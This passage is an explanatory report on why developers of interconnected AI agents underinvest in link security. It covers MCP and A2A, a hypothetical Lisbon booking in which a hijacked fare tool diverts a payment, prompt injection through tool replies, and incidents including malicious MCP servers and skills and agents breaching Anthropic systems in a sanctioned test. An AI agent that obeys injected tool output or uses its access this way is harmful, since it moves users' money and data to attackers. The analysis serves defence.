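# Underinvestment in security when AI agents from many developers interconnect

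## Connected AI agents and the costs of one developer's weak security to others

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It is built around a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer gives the model a memory, a way to plan over several steps, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. With a mail tool, for example, an agent can send an email as well as draft it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separated tools that only read or analyse from tools that act, and estimated from download figures that the acting kind grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. A bad instruction to an agent with tools that act can result in a payment or a deleted file, whereas a bad instruction to a chatbot can only produce bad text.

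A developer is a firm that builds an agent, or a tool that agents use, and decides how much to spend on securing it. Developers rarely build everything their agents need, so they often connect their products to tools and specialist agents from other firms. A link is any connection through which one developer's agent sends another instructions, data, tools or credentials. Links make agents far more useful, but they also mean a firm can lose money because of a weakness in software it neither wrote nor controls, so the security of a network of agents is an economic problem as well as a technical one.

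### What passes over a link

Most links follow an agent protocol, a shared format that spares two firms from writing custom code for each pairing. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and which connects agents to tools. A firm offers one or more tools by running a small program called an MCP server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how agents use these servers. The agent's software asks the server for its list of tools and receives each tool's name, input format and usually a description in ordinary language. The software adds this list to the text that the model works from. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, then the software sends the call and adds the result to the same text.

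The model reads the user's request together with the tool's description and result, both written by an outsider. An attacker who can alter the description or result can try prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a whole task to another. An agent that accepts such tasks publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills, how to reach it and what proof of identity it requires. Another agent reads the card and sends the task if the skills fit. Jones and Blount (2026) stress in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that the receiving agent does the work its own way, possibly with private information and internal tools that the sender never sees. This is convenient for both firms, but the sender can't easily judge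 how careful the other firm is.

Credentials, the keys and tokens that let software act in a user's name, are often passed along too. Tools that users install on their own machines create even greater exposure. An MCP registry is a catalogue where agents or their users find and install tools made by others. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Same Name, Different Server* that the code behind a name in such a registry runs with the user's own credentials and access to the user's files.

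### Who looks after the protocols, and how much they carry

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, and A2A followed on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). By then, the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 member organisations to more than 250, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation maintains the specifications but has little control over the firms that use them. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) note in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that developers can depart from an agent protocol's specification, and that such protocols spread through influence and the appeal of a large user base rather than by mandate.

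The size of that user base depends on what one counts. Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's figures of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026 and over 170,000 tools, but the two figures cover different sets. Stein began with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates, entries that no user had endorsed, and pages that were not servers, which left 19,388. The 177,436 tools belong to those 19,388 servers.

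Newer counts are several times higher. By October 2026, Tang and colleagues had found 124,267 distinct server projects across 17 marketplaces, with 1,328,233 tools in their source code. A month later, *Ads for Agents* (2026) reported that contacting servers over the internet had turned up 98,542 that offered at least one tool, with nearly 1.18 million pairings of server and tool. The official MCP registry is much smaller, with 21,643 servers in Kraishan's August snapshot. These counts suggest that about 100,000 servers are available to any agent whose developer chooses to connect it, and that most of them are not in the official registry.

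The best sign of use, as distinct from availability, comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation gives no base figure, so the ratio shows growth but not the number of calls.

Public evidence of A2A use is limited. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 Agent Cards. The Agentic AI Foundation, however, counts more than 150 organisations behind the protocol and lists working deployments, including one by the phone maker Huawei, whose built-in assistant passes tasks to agents inside other firms' apps. Both accounts can be right, because firms may keep their cards in internal registries or give the address directly to partners, and a scan of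 public websites would miss those connections.

### What securing a link involves

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the fullest official list of controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Five groups of controls matter most for links between developers.

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and both sides to prove their identity before they exchange anything. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task lasts. For example, a travel-booking agent that needs to see one week of a calendar should not hold a permanent key to the whole calendar. It also matters when permissions are checked, because a system that checks them only at start-up will keep allowing access after circumstances have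 changed.

Input checks scan everything an agent receives, including replies from trusted tools, for hostile or malformed content. Their quality varies widely. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models screen 260 artificial Agent Cards, the weakest model caught 25.8% of the attacks and the strongest caught 92.3%. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that they screen incoming cards, yet have very different levels of protection.

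Logging keeps a record of what each agent asked for and did, so that someone can later find where a fault began. Finally, a developer has to install updates promptly, but also check what it is installing. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 370 had moved their network address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Many of those moves may well have been innocent, but the protocol does not report them to software that has already installed the server, so a developer who wants to know about them has to check.

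These measures take engineers' time and slow responses a little, and strict screening will turn away some honest partners. The protocols also leave many of them optional. A2A requires neither authentication nor a cryptographic signature on an Agent Card. Even a valid signature only establishes who published the card, and the skills it advertises may still be false. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, add that neither protocol's specification yet standardises a form of identity made for agents, or a way of tracing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. The security of a link therefore depends mostly on how much the developers at its two ends decide to invest in it.

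### One booking, four developers

In a hypothetical example, one firm makes a general assistant, and three others make agents for payments, travel and mail, respectively. A customer asks the assistant to book a direct flight to Lisbon on a certain Friday for less than $500 and send the itinerary to a colleague.

The assistant reads the travel agent's card and asks it to search for a fare, giving it the dates, the customer's name and the price limit. The travel agent calls a fare-search tool, which its developer installed from a registry, and returns an offer of $420 with details of the account to pay. The assistant forwards these details to the payments agent, along with a token showing that the customer has authorised purchases up to $500. The payments agent pays and returns a receipt. The assistant then asks the mail agent, which has access to the customer's mailbox, to send the itinerary.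 In total, software from four firms has acted on the customer's one-sentence request.

Now suppose that the travel developer accepts each new version of its fare-search tool without reviewing it. An attacker gains control of the tool and releases a version that returns genuine fares but changes the account to pay. The travel agent passes the offer to the assistant, which finds a suitable flight, under the limit, from an agent it has used many times. The payments agent checks the assistant's identity, the customer's authorisation and the amount. All three are in order, so it sends $420 to the attacker.

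Every control the payments developer bought has worked, but the developer still loses $420 and the cost of handling the complaint if it refunds the customer. The travel developer, whose lapse let the attacker in, may lose only a commission. If the tool's reply had also contained a request for the customer's recent messages "to confirm the booking", the assistant might have fetched them from the mail agent, and the mail developer would have had to explain a privacy breach to its own users.

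The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical chain, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a purchasing agent and ends up approving payments, with logs that look legitimate. One organisation deployed the agent, granted it too much access and lost the money, so it has a strong reason to improve its security. If the same chain were divided among four firms, that reason would be weaker, because the loss would no longer fall on the firm that could have prevented it.

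The mail developer faces similar choices. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, on different servers, that all send email through Gmail. Some came from organisations and some from individuals, and the time since the last update ranged from 15 to 480 days. Investigating all 18 would cost the mail developer money, and part of the benefit would go to the other three firms.

### External cost, equilibrium and optimum

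Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four developers can buy a control, such as a proper review of every tool update, for $60,000 a year. A developer without the control causes expected losses of $100,000 a year (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added together). The developer itself bears $40,000 of this, and the other three bear $20,000 each. Suppose also that the control prevents the whole loss and that firms fully reimburse their users, so all losses fall on the firms.

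The other three bear $60,000 of the expected loss, and this share is the external cost of the developer's weak security. The table shows each firm's yearly cost, including both losses and spending.

| Firms that buy the control | Cost to each buyer | Cost to each non-buyer | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| One | $120,000 | $80,000 | $360,000 |
| Two | $100,000 | $60,000 | $320,000 |
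| Three | $80,000 | $40,000 | $280,000 |
| Four | $60,000 | – | $240,000 |

The social optimum is the level of security spending that minimises the total of all firms' losses and spending, and here it is reached when all four firms buy the control. But no firm will buy it on its own account, because whatever the other three do, the control costs a firm $60,000 and saves it $40,000, leaving it $20,000 worse off. The outcome in which nobody buys is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing only its own choice. Each firm then bears $100,000 a year, compared with $60,000 if all four bought.

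Link security is only partly a public good, which economists define as a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up, such as street lighting. The buyer keeps $40,000 of the benefit, and a network can exclude a careless member, as when the assistant's developer replaces the travel agent with another. But as long as the four stay connected, the other three benefit from the travel developer's care whether or not they have helped pay for it.

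An external cost does not always lead to underinvestment, which means spending below the social optimum. If $70,000 of the loss fell on the careless developer and $10,000 on each of the others, lax security would still impose an external cost, but every firm would buy the control in its own interest, and spending would be at the optimum. If the original split stayed the same but the control cost $110,000, nobody should buy it, because it would cost more than all the losses it prevents. Attackers would sometimes exploit the flaw, but there would still be no underinvestment. A list of vulnerabilities therefore cannot show whether firms are underinvesting without some idea of what the repairs cost and who bears the losses.

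The numbers also understate the problem in one respect, since each firm's calculation has the same result whatever the others do. Bucknall and colleagues describe a harder case from the history of the internet, in which a firm gains almost nothing from adopting a secure protocol unless everyone else adopts it too.

The travel developer may have competent engineers and honest accounts, and it may have bought every control that saves it more than the control costs. It still underinvests if another control would cost less than the losses it would prevent across all four firms and their users, but the developer does not buy it because too much of the saving would go to others.

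## Tracing how a compromise travels between agents and who bears the loss

How much the travel developer's carelessness harms others depends on where an attack on its agent can spread and who bears the loss. An assessment therefore starts with a table of links, with a row for each direction in which a link carries anything, because an attack can arrive in a reply as easily as in a request. In the Lisbon booking, the assistant contacted the travel agent, and the false account number came back in the reply.

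### The table for the four developers

The table below covers the main links in the example. The "chance of crossing" is the probability that an attacker who already controls the sender gets the receiver to do something harmful. All the percentages are invented.

| Sender → receiver | What passes | Chance of crossing | Who loses | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare-search tool → travel agent | Fares, account to pay, new versions of the tool | 80% | Travel developer (commission) | Tool's maker; travel developer, by reviewing updates |
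| Travel agent → assistant | Offer, account to pay, other text | 50% | Assistant's developer (complaints, lost customers) | Travel developer; assistant's developer, by screening replies |
| Assistant → payments agent | Payment order, token for up to $500 | 50% | Payments developer (refunds) | Any developer earlier in the chain; payments developer, by checking who owns the account |
| Payments agent → assistant | Receipt | 5% | Customer, if a bill stays unpaid | Payments developer |
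| Assistant → mail agent | Requests to send or fetch messages | 20% | Mail developer, customer, people who wrote to the customer | Assistant's developer; mail developer, by limiting what the assistant can fetch |
| Mail agent → assistant | Messages, including text from strangers | 30% | Whichever firms the assistant contacts next | Mail developer and assistant's developer, by screening messages |

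The chance that a compromise crosses a link depends largely on what the link carries. A receipt in a fixed format leaves little room for prompt injection, while free text leaves plenty. An attacker can exploit the link from the mail agent without controlling that agent, since anyone who knows the customer's email address can put text in the mailbox.

The false account number reaches the payments agent through the assistant, even though the travel agent never contacts the payments agent. An attacker who controls the fare-search tool has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% chance of diverting payments. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of taking over the tool in any year, and a successful diversion costs the payments developer $1 million in refunds, the price of about 2,400 such flights. The payments developer's expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year, the same amount that one careless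 developer cost each of the other three in the earlier calculation.

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier failures. For the payments agent, that means using its chance of failing against an attack that has already fooled the assistant, which may be much higher than its chance of failing against attacks in general. If both developers screen with the same language model, for example, they will tend to miss the same attacks. If the payments agent always failed when the assistant did, the 20% would become 40%, and the expected loss would double.

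The last column should name only people who have the power to act, whether or not they are legally responsible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents can count on. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations follow an agreed set of rules, but none controls another's systems, and their differing incentives cause new kinds of failure. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. With each successive tier, the organisation that deploys an agent has power over fewer of the controls.

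The running example falls into two of these tiers. The assistant's developer probably has contracts with the other three firms, so it could require the travel developer to review updates. But the travel developer may have installed its fare-search tool from a public registry without dealing with the maker, and in that case none of the four firms can require anything of the maker. Reid and colleagues also allow for risks that no existing organisation can control. For these, the last column should read "nobody at present", which is more useful to a regulator than the name of a firm that could not have helped.

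### Four incidents

In August 2025, an attacker stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software firm Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers, so the tokens gave access to those accounts. Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

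Salesloft was best placed to prevent the theft, by guarding the tokens. Its customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift less access and by keeping passwords out of their sales records. The losses fell mainly on those customers, who had their data taken and then had to check their logs and replace their credentials. If 700 organisations each spent $10,000 on that work, the total would be $7 million. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but Salesforce still had to work with Salesloft to cancel the tokens on 20 August and remove Drift from its app marketplace.

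The Postmark case, a month later, is closer to the travel developer's lapse. Postmark, an email-sending service, publishes the code for its MCP server. The security company Koi reported that someone had copied this code and released it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the 16th secretly sent the package's developer a copy of every email that passed through it.

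Koi's technology chief, Idan Dardikman, estimated that the package had reached about 300 organisations. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), he assumed that about 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. At 10 to 50 emails a day for each organisation, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. However, The Hacker News (2025) put the package's total downloads at only 1,643. The estimate could still be right, but only if about one in five of those downloads represented a different organisation using the malicious version, so it is better treated as a guess at the scale.

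The organisations that installed the package lost their privacy, and so did everyone they wrote to. The package also put Postmark's reputation at risk, though Postmark had not published it. An organisation could have caught the change by reading each update before installing it, but the people it wrote to, most of whom had probably never heard of MCP, had no way to do so.

In early 2026, attackers used a whole catalogue in a similar way. Users of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw can add abilities, called skills, from a public registry named ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, helped by an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then available and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. By 16 February, according to an update from Koi, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, of which 824, or about 8%, were malicious. The security firm Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills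 it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to a summary by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

These audits count skills rather than victims, so the number of organisations reached is unknown. The harm from a malicious skill depends on how many people install it, and a popular one could harm thousands. Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw does not isolate a skill from the agent that runs it, so an installed skill can use the agent's files, stored credentials and logged-in accounts. The "who loses" column for such a link therefore has to include everyone whose data or money the agent can reach. ClawHub could have screened skills before listing them, and users could have installed fewer or given their agents less access.

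In the fourth incident, AI agents were the attackers. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes Cathedral's draft report, which lists salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models among the material the agents reached.

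Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said customers' conversations with its models, its source code and the models themselves were never exposed. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day". *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

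This compromise reached only one organisation, and any loss fell on Anthropic, its staff and the business contacts whose details were in the systems. A criminal using the same route might have caused far more harm. Neither side has named the software vendors or the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor wrote faulty code or Anthropic misconfigured sound code. Anthropic's account of the failed direct attempts, if correct, fits a common pattern in which a firm protects its own product well but remains exposed through its suppliers.

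### What researchers have measured in deployed links

Incidents come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common weak links are. Researchers measure that by testing servers in bulk. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result: 96.6% of the remote MCP servers in one test had a flaw in the way they register new users' software. That figure depends on which servers were sampled.

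The team found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without proving who they were, and 29% required a fixed key. The other 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A program must be registered with the server before it can use OAuth, and 1,118 of these servers advertised automatic registration, which lets the program register itself. The researchers could fully test 119 of them.

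Of the 119 servers, 115 had a registration flaw, and 114 had the same one. These servers let an anonymous program choose any address to receive proof of a user's approval. An attacker could register their own address and trick a user into approving a request. The server would then send the attacker the proof needed to get into the user's account.

The 96.6% rate is solid evidence about the 119 servers tested but weak evidence about MCP servers as a whole. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,118 servers and removed 387 duplicates and 39 servers that required no login or behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls. Firms with such controls may well be more careful about registration too. In the extreme case where none of those 316 had the flaw, the rate would fall to 115 out of 435, or 26%. The test also left out the 1,310 OAuth servers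 that did not advertise automatic registration, and the search could not find servers on private networks.

The same study found that 81 of the 119 servers also requested access to another company's service on the user's behalf, which adds a second link behind the one the user sees. Twelve servers used a protection against stolen login codes on the first link but not on the second. A developer who checked only its own link to one of these twelve would have found the protection in place.

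In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested the behaviour of live servers more broadly. Working alone, Padilla examined 414 servers in July 2026 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report, so at most about 16% of the servers had one. This figure differs from the 96.6% because the tests and the servers were different, and neither is a general flaw rate for agent links. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers did not use OAuth. Some of those may still require a fixed key, so the 41% from Zhou and colleagues is a better measure of servers with no login at all.

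More recently, Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and got past security checks in a product from Amazon Web Services. The five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still waiting for them. This shows that large vendors also ship insecure products, but we can't calculate how common the flaws are without knowing how many products the firm examined.

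### Why a high flaw rate does not prove underinvestment

Flaw rates leave out both the cost of a repair and the losses it would prevent, so they cannot show underinvestment by themselves.

Some flaws cause almost no loss. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that required no login, most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so securing them would waste money. But one server, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. A count of flaws doesn't measure these differences in loss, because it gives that server the same weight as an empty demonstration.

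Other flaws can't be fully fixed, however much a developer spends. Even the best model in Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' screening test missed some attacks, so a developer that bought the best screening available would still appear in a survey as vulnerable to prompt injection. The developer could reduce the damage by giving its agent less access, but that would also make the agent less useful.

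The registration flaw, by contrast, has known remedies. A server can accept only approved addresses, or it can move to a safer registration method introduced in a later version of MCP. The flaw is therefore a plausible example of underinvestment, but the remedies have drawbacks. Developers use automatic registration because so many different programs connect that approving each one by hand would take too long, and a strict list would block some legitimate programs. Bucknall and colleagues point out another difficulty: developers who add security to a protocol already in use have to avoid interrupting the service and keep it working with older software.

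The figures also depend on timing. Researchers usually give a developer time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and 49 of Padilla's 68 reports were still within a 90-day repair period. A survey taken on one day will count flaws that developers are about to fix along with flaws they intend to ignore.

Ordinary login services have high flaw rates too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login services left at least one known threat unaddressed. This could mean that firms everywhere spend too little on login security, or that many of these flaws rarely lead to losses. To decide between these explanations, an assessor can start with the table of links, which helps to estimate the losses that a repair would prevent.

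### Common errors in the table

The most common mistake is probably leaving out indirect links. The travel developer knows it connects to a fare-search tool and the assistant, so it may list only those two links. Its table would then omit the payments developer, which pays for the refunds. To avoid this, an assessor has to follow each chain until nothing harmful could pass any further.

A connection between services stays open for as long as its token works, whether or not anyone remembers setting it up. Even experienced investigators can underestimate how far a compromise has spread. The first advisory on the Drift theft, dated 26 August 2025, repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google's team reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small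 number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

A table can also hide a shared supplier. Suppose the travel and mail developers each rely on an outside tool with a 10% chance of compromise in any year. If the tools come from unrelated makers, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they come from the same maker and fail together, the chance is 10%. The expected number of compromises is the same in both cases, but a year in which both tools are compromised is ten times as likely when they share a maker. According to SC Media, 335 of the 341 malicious skills in the ClawHub audit seemed to belong to a single campaign, which is a real example of a common source.

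Shared suppliers can also make a safeguard useless. The assistant's developer might compare each offer with one from a second travel agent. If both agents use the same compromised fare-search tool, they will return the same false account number, and the comparison will make the developer more confident in a fraudulent offer.

When the payments developer refunds a customer's $420, the loss moves from the customer to the developer. A table that lists $420 under both counts the loss twice, which overstates the total and makes a control look more worthwhile than it is. The customer's wasted afternoon is a separate loss and belongs in the table.

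Finally, the rows go out of date quickly. In Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry, half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. Two in five had done so without a change in any identifier. The registry keeps no version history of the tools, so a developer cannot look up what a tool did when it was first approved. Turnover is also high elsewhere. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Each row therefore needs a date, and the developer should check it again whenever the software at either end changes.

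## Comparing one developer's best spending with the social optimum

A table of links helps an assessor estimate what a compromise would cost and who would pay. The next step is to work out how much a developer should spend to prevent it. The control in the earlier four-firm example was all or nothing, at $60,000 a year, but most security budgets are adjustable, and each extra dollar usually buys less protection than the one before. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb built the standard model of how much a single firm should spend.

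### The Gordon–Loeb model

In the model, v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security, L is the firm's loss from a breach, and z is the amount of extra spending. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability of a breach after that spending. The expected loss starts at vL and falls to S(z, v) × L, so the firm's net benefit is:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that the probability never reaches zero. They also assume that the firm cares only about its expected cost. The net benefit is then greatest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, because earlier dollars save more than they cost and later dollars save less.

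To calculate a figure, the firm needs a formula for S. One simple choice is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer of the general assistant faces a 50% chance of a breach this year (v = 0.5), would lose $10 million if one occurred, and has an α of 0.00001 per dollar. With this α, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach to 25%, and the second $100,000 lowers it to about 17%.

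With this formula, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)². Setting that equal to one and solving for z gives:

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

For the assistant's developer, αvL is 50 and its square root is about 7.07, so the best z is about $607,000. This spending cuts the chance of a breach to 7.1% and the expected loss from $5 million to about $707,000.

### The 37% limit and where it fails

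The developer's best spending is about 12% of the $5 million it would otherwise expect to lose. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss for two classes of breach function. The first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, includes the assistant's formula when β = 1, and the second is S = v^(αz + 1). When β = 1, the limit is 25%, which a firm reaches only if αvL equals 4.

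*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the limit to any log-convex breach function, meaning one where each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Independent protections tend to have this property because their effects multiply. For example, if two unrelated filters each let through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both.

To prove the bound, let z be the best level of spending and R the expected loss that remains at that level. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a share 1/R of what remains. Each earlier dollar removed at least that share of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss was at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a fraction of that original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which is at most 1/e because y × e^(−y) never exceeds 1/e.

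The limit fails when later spending removes a growing share of the remaining risk. Suppose an attacker will try one of a firm's ten doors at random, the expected loss without locks is $1 million, and a lock costs $90,000. Each lock reduces the expected loss by $100,000, so the firm should buy all ten and spend 90% of the original expected loss. Each lock removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a tenth for the first lock to all of it for the last. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on the smoothness of S brings the figure close to 100%.

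Fixed costs can also justify spending above the limit, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledged. The $60,000 control in the earlier example was worth buying for the group even though it cost 60% of the $100,000 expected loss, because nobody could buy only part of it. Many controls on links are similarly indivisible. For example, a developer either gives each agent its own cryptographic keys or doesn't. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to a single large purchase.

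### Adding the losses of others

Now suppose that a breach of the assistant would also cause $30 million in losses to the payments, travel and mail developers, their users, and anyone whose messages the attacker reads. To find the social optimum, we replace the $10 million loss with the full $40 million and leave everything else unchanged. αvL becomes 200, its square root is about 14.14, and the best z is about $1,314,000.

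Four times the loss justifies only about twice the spending because each additional dollar of protection saves less than the one before. If the developer buys protection in blocks of $100,000, the first block saves it $2.5 million, the second $833,000, and the sixth $119,000. The seventh would save only $89,000, so the developer stops at six. Counting everyone's losses multiplies each saving by four, which makes the seventh block well worth buying. The thirteenth block then saves $110,000 and the fourteenth only $95,000, so the group would stop at thirteen. In the formula, the saving from the last dollar is inversely proportional to the square of (αz + 1), so doubling that term offsets a fourfold loss.

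The developer spends about $707,000 less than the social optimum. Spending that much more would reduce total expected losses by about $1.41 million, but the developer itself would save only $354,000, so it has no reason of its own to spend the extra money.

Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added external costs to the model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) summarises the extension, in which the total loss is the firm's private loss plus the loss to other organisations and individuals, and the 37% limit applies to that total. For the assistant, the limit rises from $1.84 million to $7.36 million. Both limits are above the social optimum of $1.31 million, so a developer could follow the original 37% rule and still spend too little or too much. A developer can use the limit to reject very large budgets, but not to detect underinvestment.

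*Delegation Rights* (2026) uses the same kind of curve to model people who let an AI agent operate their accounts on an online platform. The cost to the platform and third parties, from fraud or privacy leaks for example, equals a baseline risk divided by one plus a multiple of the agent developer's investment. The paper assumes this formula, so it doesn't show that real links behave this way.

### When a firm also chooses how much AI to deploy

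The calculation so far takes the assistant's size and reach as given. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) lets a firm choose both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider deployment earns more but gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. A breach costs society (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, where e is now the loss to others per dollar the firm loses. For the assistant, e is 3.

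If the firm defends its AI at all, its best defence spending per unit of AI deployed is √(λθ) − 1, where λ reflects the size of losses and θ the capability of the AI. At the social optimum, (1 + e)λ replaces λ, so spending per unit is √((1 + e)λθ) − 1. The higher loss also makes deployment less worthwhile, so the socially optimal level of deployment is lower than the firm would choose.

With Choi's illustrative values for financial services and e = 1, a firm left to itself deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 1.07 on defence, or 0.58 per unit. Putting the same values into the formulas for the social optimum gives 0.53 units of AI and defence spending of 0.65, or 1.24 per unit. The firm therefore spends more in total than is socially best, but less than half as much per unit. An attack on the AI-related part of its systems succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 45% at the social optimum.

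A developer's total security budget can therefore mislead an assessor who ignores how much the developer has connected. The assistant's developer might reduce other people's losses more cheaply by dropping a rarely used link or narrowing the assistant's access to the mailbox than by spending more on security. Choi assumes that more capable AI comes with broader access, but notes that firms can weaken this relationship by restricting what each system can reach.

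### Protection that diverts attackers

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not react to the firm's defences. A real attacker may look for an easier target, in which case one firm's protection can harm another.

Suppose an attacker plans to rob one of two rival travel developers and will choose whichever looks easier. The victim will lose $100,000. Each developer can spend $30,000 on a measure that makes the other look easier to rob but would not stop the attacker. If neither buys it, each has an even chance of being robbed and an expected loss of $50,000. If only one buys it, that developer spends $30,000 and avoids the robbery. If both buy it, they spend $60,000 between them without preventing the robbery, and each again has an even chance of being robbed, so each has an expected cost of $80,000. Neither will drop the measure, because a developer that dropped it alone would lose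 $100,000 for certain.

Most real controls block some attacks and divert others. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, found that diversion gives firms an extra incentive to overinvest when an attacker chooses where to strike. Whether this outweighs the usual incentive to underinvest depends partly on how much the firms share, according to de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*. In their model, firms share confidential documents, and an attacker who breaks into one firm takes every document stored there. If the attacker picks a firm at random, firms always spend too little. If the attacker sees every firm's defences before picking the best target, firms spend too much when they share little and too little when they share a lot. The team proved this second result for networks where all firms have equivalent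 positions, and found the same pattern in networks with one firm at the centre.

The assistant is at the centre of such a network, linked to three other firms. If each of them has one document and a 10% chance of passing it to the assistant, the assistant holds 1.3 documents on average, including its own, and its developer would bear most of the loss from a break-in. If the chance rises to 90%, the assistant holds 3.7 documents on average, and the other firms would bear most of the loss.

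Agents that pass on payment tokens and private messages are probably closer to the second case, so underinvestment seems more likely than overinvestment on their links. Attacks through registries also suggest underinvestment, because the malicious skills on ClawHub affected whoever installed them, which resembles a random attack more than a targeted one. Overinvestment is more plausible for defences that mainly protect a firm's own data and that attackers can observe before they choose a target.

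### Private defence and shared detection

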